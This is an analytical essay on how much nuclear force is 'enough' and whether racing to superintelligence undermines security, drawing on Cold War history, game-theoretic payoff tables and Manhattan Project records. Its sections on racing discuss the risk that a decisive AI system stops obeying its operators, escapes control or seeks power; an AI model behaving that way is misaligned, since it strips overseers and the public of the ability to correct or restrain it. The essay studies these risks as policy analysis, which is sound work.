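### Nixon's four criteria

By the late 1960s, American officials expected the Soviet Union to match the US in intercontinental missiles within a year. Nixon had promised to restore "clear-cut American military superiority", but a week after taking office he told reporters that "sufficiency" was a better term than superiority or parity (Air and Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*).

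In June 1969 the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969) defined the term for attacks on the United States:

- high confidence that the US could retaliate well enough to deter a surprise attack on its strategic forces;
- no incentive for the Soviet Union to strike first in a crisis;
- no Soviet ability to cause significantly more deaths and industrial damage in the US than the Soviet Union would suffer itself;
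- defences that keep the damage from small attacks and accidental launches low.

None of these criteria includes a number, and the one about deaths makes sufficiency depend partly on Soviet deaths. Suppose that a war would kill 100 million people on each side, and the Soviet Union then built shelters that would save 50 million of its own. The US would fail the test even though no American was in greater danger, and it would have to build more weapons or shelters. The criteria were also provisional. The National Security Council's *U.S. Strategic Capabilities* ordered a study, due that October, of how to change them.

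Nixon did not treat sufficiency as a reason to spend less. In a memoir that appeared in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, his adviser Henry Kissinger recalled that Nixon consistently chose the highest budget the Pentagon offered. The pressure to economise came from Congress.

### The case for superiority

How much is enough depends on a guess about what will deter the other side, and Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, thought Americans had guessed wrong. He argued in 1977 that the Soviet Union believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. He had served on a secret panel that reached a similar conclusion. He recalled in a WGBH interview that the Carter administration first rejected the finding, then came to much the same view and changed American war plans. If Pipes was right, a threat to destroy Soviet cities might not deter leaders who expected shelters, defences and a first strike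 on American missiles to keep their losses bearable.

Gray and Payne, in *Victory Is Possible* (1980), rejected the belief that nobody could survive a nuclear war. They wanted the US to plan to defeat the Soviet Union while keeping its own losses low enough to recover. By attacking Soviet forces and defending its own territory, they argued, the US should be able to hold its casualties to about 20 million, which would make its threats more credible. Their argument is strongest for threats meant to protect allies. A president might conceivably use nuclear weapons to save Western Europe if he expected 20 million American deaths, but probably not if he expected his country to be destroyed.

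Kissinger came to a similar view. "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" he asked at a press conference in Moscow in July 1974, after arms talks. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) reprints this alongside his 1979 testimony to the Senate, in which he regretted the question and put it down to fatigue. He still thought the race was futile if both sides kept the balance, but if America alone dropped out, younger Soviet leaders might work out how to use superiority. He answered the question more directly in a speech in September 1979, arguing that American strategy had relied on superior nuclear forces while the Soviet Union relied on its local and regional advantages, so nuclear equality would upset the whole basis of NATO's defence.

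The political scientist Matthew Kroenig makes the most systematic modern case for having a larger arsenal than a rival. In a 2013 article, he examined 52 pairings of nuclear states in crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. He argues that that state would suffer less in a war and can therefore accept a greater risk of one.

Suppose a state gains S if its rival backs down, gains nothing if it concedes, and loses C in a nuclear war. It can then accept a risk of war of up to S / (S + C). If S is 1, a state that would lose 9 can accept a 10% risk, while a less protected rival that would lose 19 can accept only 5%. The better-protected state could therefore keep raising the risk after its rival had to back down.

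### The case against it

The same arithmetic also supports the critics. If the state that would lose 19 cares three times as much about the dispute, its limit rises to about 14% and it should win. And if one side would lose 1,000 times what is at stake in a war and the other 2,000 times, their limits are about 0.1% and 0.05%. It is hard to believe any leader could tell those limits apart in a crisis.

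Robert Jervis had made this kind of argument in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979). He argued that once each side can destroy the other whatever happens, a leader gains little from knowing the enemy would suffer even more. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Charles Glaser praised Kroenig for taking on a big question but thought he had not overcome this older reasoning. Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* quotes a warning by Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, that a nuclear war could kill over 100 million Americans, as many Soviet citizens and as many Europeans.

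The statistical evidence is also divided. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied about 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force others to act, and found that nuclear states were no more successful than others (CNAS (2014)). *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz (2026)) cites a later result by the same researchers, in which nuclear states facing non-nuclear opponents got their way in 16% of attempts, compared with 33% for non-nuclear states. This doesn't prove that the weapons weakened them, because nuclear states may simply make harder demands. Kroenig's result doesn't prove that larger arsenals won the crises either, because a stronger state may avoid the crises it expects to lose.

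Both camps cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as evidence. The US had far more nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union did withdraw its missiles from Cuba. But the Air Force could not guarantee that an air strike would destroy every missile, and Burr notes that the prospect of even one surviving was enough to deter a US attack. Nuclear superiority may have helped the US bargain, but it didn't make Kennedy willing to fight.

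### What limited the arsenal?

| Who set the test | Stated point of "enough" | Forces built or planned |
|---|---|---|
| The Navy, around 1960 | 232 targets, 40 to 45 submarines | Over 3,200 weapons in the first joint war plan |
| McNamara, 1964 | 25% of the population and two-thirds of industry, which 400 delivered weapons could destroy | 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles, plus bombers |
| Nixon, 1969 | Four criteria without numbers | Multiple warheads on land and submarine missiles |

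Budgets did more than any of these tests to limit the number of missiles. The figure of 1,000 Minuteman missiles was a compromise between McNamara and the Air Force, which wanted many more. Assured destruction gave the civilians a good argument, but they did not derive 1,000 from it.

The limit also applied only to missiles, not to warheads. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* proposed keeping 1,000 Minuteman missiles but putting several warheads on each of 400 of them. With three warheads on each of those 400 and one on each of the rest, the 1,000 missiles would carry 1,800 warheads.

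Treaties had a similar weakness. The first US-Soviet agreement on offensive weapons, in 1972, limited missile launchers but allowed more warheads on each missile. The Vladivostok agreement of 1974 set a ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side, six times McNamara's 400 weapons even if each missile carried only one warhead. In 1983 a presidential commission complained that a decade of proposals had produced no ratified treaty on strategic offensive weapons.

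The American nuclear stockpile shrank more because of technology than because of doctrine. According to the Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, the number of weapons fell by 30% between 1967 and 1983, and their total explosive power fell by 75% between 1960 and 1983. The institute mainly credits military considerations such as better accuracy. Against a hardened target, a warhead that lands twice as close needs about an eighth of the explosive power. The stockpile also included short-range and defensive weapons, so this decline is compatible with Burr's judgement that the US did not substantially cut its missile and bomber forces until the Cold War was over, when the Soviet Union was no longer competing.

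China and France concentrated on simple deterrence and built relatively small nuclear forces, while the US and the Soviet Union produced over 70,000 warheads between them. A great power can therefore stop building early, at least if it mainly wants to deter attacks on itself. The US also needed its arsenal to protect distant allies, and the Air Force wanted it to be able to win a war.

### Two rivals instead of one

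China has since enlarged its arsenal, and Americans are again arguing about how much is enough. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission concluded that the threat from Russia and China together required a US force that was larger, different in composition, or both. A reasonable argument for this is that a force built to deter Russia might have too little left after a war with Russia to deter China. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) doubted that more weapons would solve the problem, because superiority had often failed to bring the promised advantages.

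Preble and Ruiz complain that prominent supporters of expansion since then, including former defence officials and the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, have not estimated how large a force would be enough. Their own standard is a force that can survive any first strike and inflict unacceptable damage in return. But they apply it only to attacks on the US and set aside the defence of allies, where the case for a larger arsenal has always been strongest.

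A second rival does not necessarily make the requirement open-ended. If 400 delivered weapons were enough to deter each rival, 800 would be enough to deter both, however many missiles they built, provided that enough American weapons survived. Counterforce, which targets the rivals' own weapons, sets no fixed total. If the US aimed two warheads at every missile silo, it would need 600 more warheads to cover 300 new silos, and its rivals could respond by building more silos.

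Some of the best-known advocates of victory have become more modest. A review on vLex noted that within about ten years Gray had dropped the claim about 20 million casualties. Payne now considers American nuclear superiority over China implausible, and wants to deny China any confidence that it could win by escalating a war.

### Does AI have an equivalent of the submarine?

Burke could name a stopping point mainly because his submarines would survive. Suppose the US must deliver 400 weapons and 80% of those it launches work. It needs about 560 weapons if 90% survive a first strike, 1,000 if half survive, and 2,000 if a quarter survive. The US therefore needs more whenever the enemy gets better at destroying its weapons.

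The Soviet Union also had no good defence. Enthoven's office estimated that deaths on both sides would be very high whether the US defended no cities, 25 cities or about 52 cities against missiles. If defences had worked well, each side would have needed more weapons to overcome them.

Advanced AI has no obvious equivalent to the missile submarine. A large data centre is more like a bomber base, because it stays in one place and is hard to hide. Copies of a model's weights are easy to hide, but they are useless for retaliation without enough computing power to run the model. A state could keep a secret stock of cyberweapons, but unlike hydrogen bombs, they could stop working if a rival repaired the flaws they depend on, which it might do without knowing the weapons existed.

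The gains from AI may not level off as the gains from nuclear weapons do. A four-hundredth bomb adds little because the first 200 would already have destroyed most of what matters. But if Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence would keep inventing new weapons, more capability could keep increasing its owner's military advantage.

The most plausible stopping point for AI may therefore be the old nuclear one, the ability to retaliate. A country whose submarines stay hidden keeps that ability even if its AI is second best. A national project could be limited to protecting those submarines and their communications, and the Navy could test the results by hunting its own submarines with the best AI available. This would stay manageable only while submarines remained easier to hide than to find. The government would also have to accept that a force built for retaliation could not do everything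 the government wanted, which McNamara refused to accept in 1961.

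## Does racing to superintelligence defeat the security it is meant to bring?

Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, even against a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, and also assume that governments know it and put their own survival first. They argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous, even for the country most likely to win.

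Katzke and Futerman rely only on premises their opponents already hold, and they don't try to show that those premises are true. From these premises, they derive three dangers that a racing state would have to overcome: war with its rivals, loss of control over the system, and concentration of power at home.

### War before the project is finished

A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to make its nuclear weapons useless has a strong reason to stop the rival before the system works, while those weapons are still a threat. Katzke and Futerman expect it to attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones. An attack on the US would risk nuclear retaliation, but the attacker might hope to keep the war limited, and might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which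 the countries that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

They see only three ways for the US to avoid this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then China would not be racing and the US would have no need to. The US might keep its project secret, which they think unlikely because of the energy, buildings and researchers involved. Or China might think it could still win, but in that case the race is too close for either country to have a lead it could use to work on safety.

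Better security would not remove the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the model, the US has helped China catch up, but if they can't, China's main alternative is to use force. Very tight security would probably also concentrate the project in a few places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

The best reply is that countries rarely attack nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, that an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and that it is hard to imagine China or the US going to war over work that looks harmless. A supporter of racing has assumed that leaders understand the stakes, so they can't use the first of these points, but they can use the others. Still, Rendall and colleagues note that the US risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. They think a government would be most likely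 to take such a risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

War could also start without anyone planning it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that even a mistaken belief that AI had exposed a country's submarines to its rivals might put nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert. Rendall and colleagues, who include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, add that an AI race would make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because much of the world's advanced chips come from there.

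A deliberate preventive war therefore seems less likely than Katzke and Futerman suggest. But a race meant to provide security can fail without making nuclear war probable, because even an extra risk of a few per cent would be a very large loss of security.

### Why a decisive system would be harder to control

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects a superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage should, for two reasons, think people more likely to lose control of it. They take no position on how likely that loss of control is.

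One reason to think that racing to superintelligence undermines security is that a system that could defeat the Chinese and Russian armed forces could probably defeat the American ones too. If it stopped obeying its operators, the country that built it would be as helpless as its enemies.

Racing for a decisive advantage may also make losing control of the AI more likely. To provide that advantage, a superintelligence would have to beat every other advanced AI system that existed when it was finished, as well as today's armies. Rivals could match gradual progress, so a decisive lead probably requires very fast improvement, perhaps with AI systems designing their successors. Methods for controlling one system might fail on another ten times as capable, and researchers might have only weeks to find new ones.

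The two effects multiply. Suppose that gradual progress carries a 5% chance of losing control, and that losing control would do 10 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.5 units. If fast progress raises the chance to 20% and the harm to 100 units, the expected harm is 20 units, or 40 times as much.

This part of the argument is about the danger of superintelligence itself, much of which a country would face even if it built a decisive system slowly and alone. Racing adds to this danger by moving people and money from safety research to capabilities, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

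Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race also makes much AI safety research less valuable, even if its funding stays the same. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system is below the highest level of capability it can handle safely. Much safety research consists of tests that can warn a developer when it is about to cross that level, but the warning is useful only if the developer can stop.

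Supporters of racing can answer that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and will soon need them as assistants, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as one of the better arguments for a race. They reply that researchers need enough time with each generation of systems. If a race doubles the pace, a system that researchers would have used for a year becomes obsolete in six months, so they know less when its successor arrives.

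### Can a lead pay for safety?

Aschenbrenner answered that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume that China would not attack in the meantime, that the US could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and that the US would want to use its lead for safety. They saw little sign that the Trump administration cared whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. The White House accord of September 2026 is some evidence that the administration does care, but it commits nobody to giving up any part of a lead.

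The danger of war makes the plan even harder to carry out. A lead long enough to allow a year of safety work is probably also long enough for China to see that it is losing. If the lead is short, China has less reason to attack, but the US has less time for safety work. The plan works best if the US has a long lead that China cannot see, which requires secrecy that Katzke and Futerman consider unlikely.

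### Who would control it at home?

Whoever controlled a decisive weapon, whether a company's executives, a project's director or a few security officials, would have an advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much more likely to succeed. They compare the problem to that of soldiers given an illegal order. A superintelligence would need constitutional principles that outranked its operators' instructions, and designing them is a task for political philosophers and lawyers as well as engineers. A fast and secret project would leave little time for that work and give the public no say in it.

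The US could win the race and still lose its democracy, which is a serious objection to racing in order to defend democracy. The objection doesn't show that holding back is better, because a Chinese victory might end American democracy too. It also may not deter some of the people who would make the decision, if they expect to hold the power themselves.

### Would the winner get a decisive advantage at all?

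A supporter of racing could avoid much of this problem by giving up the assumption that superintelligence is decisive, but would then lose the main reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that assumption. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels, where a system at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The winner would then need a very large lead, and its rivals would have several ways to prevent it from gaining one.

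Theft is the easiest way for a rival to erase the leader's advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rated AI companies' cybersecurity in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level scale, where the highest level can withstand the best-funded state attackers. A rival could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. The leader might still pull far ahead if its AI systems improved themselves fast enough, but that is also when people are most likely to lose control of them, and the state that built them could not then use its advantage.

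### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Even if a race is bad for everyone, governments may be unable to avoid one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because racing is so dangerous that a state would not want to do it if its rival held back.

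Katzke and Futerman's payoff table seems to contain an error. By convention, the first number in each cell is the payoff for the player who chooses the row. Read that way, a state whose rival races gets 2 for holding back and 1 for racing. If the rival holds back, the state gets 10 for holding back and 0 for racing. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma. Swapping the two cells with unequal payoffs, with the US payoff listed first, gives the game they describe in words.

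| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the US gets a payoff of 10 by also holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the US gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing.

If p is the probability that China holds back, the US can expect a payoff of 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

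The 11% figure depends on how much worse it is to be left behind than to race side by side. In the corrected table, the difference is only 1. If being left behind is worth −20 and the other numbers stay the same, the US needs to be about 72% sure that China won't race. If a race between the two is also terrible, at −19, the figure falls back to 11%. Much of the disagreement about racing is over the size of this difference. The more likely someone thinks the US is to survive a close race, the more they think it risks by trusting China.

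Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the trust dilemma in stages, starting from the case for racing and changing one payoff at a time:

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

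They ask readers to look only at the order of the numbers. In the first two rows, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They say racing is no longer dominant in the third row. That is true in the strict sense, but racing is still never worse than holding back, because it gives the same result if the rival holds back and a better one if the rival races. A cautious government would therefore still race. Only the last row is a trust dilemma.

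Their conclusion therefore depends on the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research, common rules and a lower risk of war. For a sceptic who doubts that China and the US could achieve these, the third row still applies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because each country's choice affects the other's.

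### A 10% risk against a 20% risk

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational government builds superintelligence despite a risk of human extinction. The US is about to finish its system and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build one if the US holds back. That would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance, which the US government considers equally bad. It goes ahead because 10% is the lower risk.

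A verified agreement could reverse this choice. The US would be safer holding back if the agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%.

Inspections could help even if they didn't deter China at all. Suppose that China would still try 20% of the time, that inspectors would catch an attempt with probability d, and that the US would respond to a caught attempt by quickly building its own system first, at the same 10% risk. The total risk of holding back would be 20% × (1 − 0.9d). To bring this below 10%, inspectors would need to catch only about 56% of attempts, provided they caught them early enough for the US to finish first.

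The example also leaves out the risks of war and of a coup at home. Suppose building the system carried an 8% risk of a disastrous war and a 5% risk of a coup, in addition to the 10% risk of losing control. If the three risks were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 21%, and the US would do slightly better to hold back even without inspections.

But a government may not weigh these outcomes as its citizens would. Suppose that holding back leaves a 20% chance of China building a superintelligence, which would have a 10% chance of escaping control and would otherwise give China dominance. A president who thinks dominance is as bad as extinction sees a 20% risk in holding back. A citizen who thinks dominance is one fifth as bad sees the equivalent of a 20% × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 5.6%, risk of extinction, and would rather hold back than accept a 10% risk of extinction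 from racing. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

Katzke and Futerman want their argument to work even for such officials, so they count extinction and subjection as equally bad. The argument works only if the officials believe the dangers are large. A president who put the risk of losing control at 1% would need much stronger assurances about China.

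### Could anyone verify restraint?

Katzke and Futerman adopt an explanation by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman for why arms control treaties are rare. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that they learn how to defeat that state. This balance is easiest to strike when the banned technology looks different from civilian technology and is not used throughout the economy.

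AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need the largest data centres, which are visible to satellites, and because nothing in the economy would depend on a system that did not yet exist. A state could keep its training sites away from its military computers, so that inspectors would not need to visit the military ones. Whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide further checks. But they concede in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make control harder.

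In December 2026 Anthropic published figures that make this concession more important. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. Commercial data centres can hold that many, so an inspector could not tell from a satellite photograph which one was breaking a treaty. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same ability fivefold every year, the job would take about 230 chips after three years.

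*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June. A treaty could also use the lower threshold, but inspectors would then have to monitor many more sites.

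Detection is still worth pursuing for several reasons. Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, and a reply to backslashN noted that the most capable ones may have used more computing power. A superintelligence might need much more than any of them. A project also needs computing power for experiments and for running its finished systems, and a state could hardly run billions of automated scientists on a few hundred chips. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

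Small projects may also benefit less from new algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A small, hidden laboratory could copy the technique and gain very little.

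Besides computing power, inspectors could measure pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits partly on this loss. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. But pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, and outsiders could not check it without access to the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give independent evaluators such access. The plan would work for a company that wanted to cooperate, but not for a secret government site.

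Kaplan's figures therefore weaken but don't refute the claim that a superintelligence project would be easy to detect. If a project can hide, inspectors may miss it, but so may a rival that would otherwise attack it, which makes secrecy a more realistic way for a racing state to avoid war. But a rival that can't see what is happening may assume the worst. The dangers of losing control and of a coup at home would remain either way.

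Some cooperation doesn't need verification. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish safety methods that work. During the Cold War, the US told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a way to prevent a race that doesn't require states to trust each other. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", a state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every government expected this response, none would try to build superintelligence.

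Barnett and Scher think such a system would be stable only if states could detect and sabotage each other's projects before they reached a dangerous level. If a state needs three months to notice a project and another month to disable it, for example, a rival that can finish in three months will succeed. Each project would also need security that kept out terrorists but not foreign spies. Repeated sabotage might stop working as each side fixed its weaknesses.

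Better algorithms are a problem here too, because a state can't bomb them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the system to slow AI progress for a while but not stop it permanently. They also worry that if AI projects became very hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left, and a government might fire them at the wrong data centre. Rivals policing each other might also build AI systems designed to prevail over an adversary, which could make those systems more likely to seek power.

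Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether sabotage is worth the danger. Its best use might be to gain time for negotiations, but repeated attacks on a country's laboratories may make that country unwilling to negotiate.

### Comparing the alternatives

Barnett and Scher rate the level of each risk in four possible futures. "Lock-in" means that a harmful regime or harmful values become permanent.

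| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The national project gets its one good rating because a central authority could keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. The ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt. Each rating describes a scenario once it is in place. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy, so a government would also have to consider the risks of trying to arrange one and failing.

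They list seven ways in which a national project could fail:

- China overtakes the US.
- Dangerous capabilities spread.
- War breaks out.
- The technology reaches its limits.
- The AI is misaligned.
- The project gains no decisive advantage.
- The government abuses its power or can't use the advantage.

A project with a 90% chance of avoiding each of these would have only a 48% chance of avoiding all seven, if they were independent. Many of them are related, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

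### After the race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race must have a definite goal, which is why nobody speaks of a "GDP race". They take the goal of an AI race to be a decisive strategic advantage, but they don't think the winner could relax after reaching it. Solving alignment would directly remove only one of the five catastrophic risks they describe, the takeover of the world by misaligned AI. People could still misuse an obedient system or gradually hand over power to machines, rivals could still start a war, and rapid change could still cause society to collapse. Even if the first system was safe, a later one could be misaligned.

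Barnett and Scher ask how the winner would reach a state with no significant yearly risk of human extinction. One possibility they raise is that it would use AI to keep other countries under surveillance. Even after winning the race, the US would then have to police the rest of the world permanently. If that arrangement still left a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the risk over 50 years would be nearly 40%.

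## How did the Manhattan Project and Apollo define success?

The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb that worked, and Apollo had to bring an astronaut back alive from the Moon. Both had a result anyone could recognise. People who want a national AGI project often cite one or the other, usually as an example of effort, but what happened after each project succeeded matters more here. The US government stopped funding Moon landings after six, but nuclear weapons work continued under a new agency, which tested a far more powerful bomb seven years after the war.

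### The bomb as a task

Groves and Conant charged the new laboratory at Los Alamos with the "development and final manufacture of an instrument of war" (*Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, 1943). General Leslie Groves ran the project for the Army, and James Conant was President Roosevelt's science adviser. Two months later, the physicist Robert Serber told newly arrived scientists that the object was "to produce a practical military weapon in the form of a bomb" (Spivey, *The Los Alamos Primer*, 2023). Roosevelt was confident that they would complete the work as quickly as possible (*Roosevelt's letter to Groves*, 1943).

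Oppenheimer's job was to build a bomb, and none of these statements of the task mentioned Germany, though fear of a German bomb was the main reason the government was racing to build one. In September 1941 Conant had said that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Moving Forward*, 2014).

Roosevelt gave the Manhattan Project final approval in December 1942, and the first bomb test took place 31 months later. The project had a clear end point, but its cost still reached $2.2 billion, about 15 times the original estimate of $148 million (Stine 2009, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*).

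Stine compares the two projects with federal research on energy, which grew after the oil embargo of 1973.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 | 1974–2008 |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Goal | A working bomb | A Moon landing and safe return | Several, sometimes in conflict |

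The energy programme cost the most and had no clear point of completion. It was supposed to diversify the country's energy sources, produce technology that companies could sell, and protect the environment. The government was the main customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, whereas energy research succeeded only if private buyers wanted the results. AI is closer to energy research, both in lacking a clear point of completion and in depending on private buyers.

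### When the German threat disappeared

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, worked on the bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left the project before Christmas that year, when it was clear that there would be no German bomb. Wellerstein (2012) cautions in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that the familiar story of a resignation on principle is more complicated than it seems. Rotblat first published his account in 1985, four decades later, and did not claim to remember Groves's exact words.

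Hardly anyone followed him. CERN Courier calls it remarkable that few people at the laboratory questioned whether to continue, even though Germany was close to defeat and they knew Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Common Dreams uses this history to argue against a Manhattan Project for AI.

Two weeks before Germany surrendered, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) reported that a German atomic bomb no longer seemed possible in the war. Groves did not suggest that this changed anything. The project's "primary mission" was to develop bombs for use against Japan, which he said had always been the expected target. By then the project had spent about $1.5 billion.

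There was a serious case for continuing the Manhattan Project, since Groves expected the bomb to shorten the war and save American lives. But although the project had a bounded objective, nobody had written a rule for whether to stop if its premise was wrong and Germany was not a competitor. An American AGI project could have the same gap. If Congress founded one because China was racing to superintelligence, and intelligence later showed that China was not, the project's staff would still have the job of building the system.

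Some scientists objected to how the government meant to use the bomb. In June 1945, a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb to international observers in a desert or on a barren island. The Franck Report warned that the US could not prevent an arms race by keeping secrets or buying up uranium. Days later, a scientific panel that included Oppenheimer reported that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

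By July the bomb was nearly finished, and the argument had moved from whether to build it to what to do with it. That month the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition to President Truman. They argued that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack on the US, and they asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

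### From the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb

Stine treats the Manhattan Project's mission as complete when Japan surrendered, although workers assembled more bombs afterwards. In 1946 Congress created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the laboratories and factories at the start of 1947.

In April 1945, before the first bomb existed, Groves wrote in a memorandum that the US "must maintain the leadership" it held in atomic energy. He listed what this would require, including controlling the world's uranium, improving the bomb, and doing fundamental research. The memorandum therefore contains both a mission the project could finish and an open-ended one for its successors.

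After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission asked its scientific advisers whether it was making "all appropriate progress in assuring the common defense and security". Building any single weapon could not settle that question, because the commission could always do more.

The General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, met in October 1949 to consider a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "super". It thought such a programme had a better than even chance of success within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949), but all eight members present opposed it.

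One of their reasons was that the hydrogen bomb had no inherent limit on its power. Once designers could ignite it, they could make it more powerful by adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, until it was too heavy to deliver. The committee expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area. (The area grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the energy.) Six members, including Conant, who had insisted in 1941 that the US get the atomic bomb first, wrote that the US should never build the hydrogen bomb.

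They did not assume that the Soviet Union would hold back too. If it built and used a hydrogen bomb, they argued, the US could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two members, wanted to invite all countries to pledge not to develop the weapon, and thought the US could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. None of the eight wanted to end nuclear weapons work. In the same report, they recommended more effort on battlefield weapons and studies of how to produce more bomb material.

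The commissioners told Truman that they could not settle the question themselves, according to a memorandum in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. In January 1950 he directed them to continue work on all kinds of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The US tested one in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some of the same physics in 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

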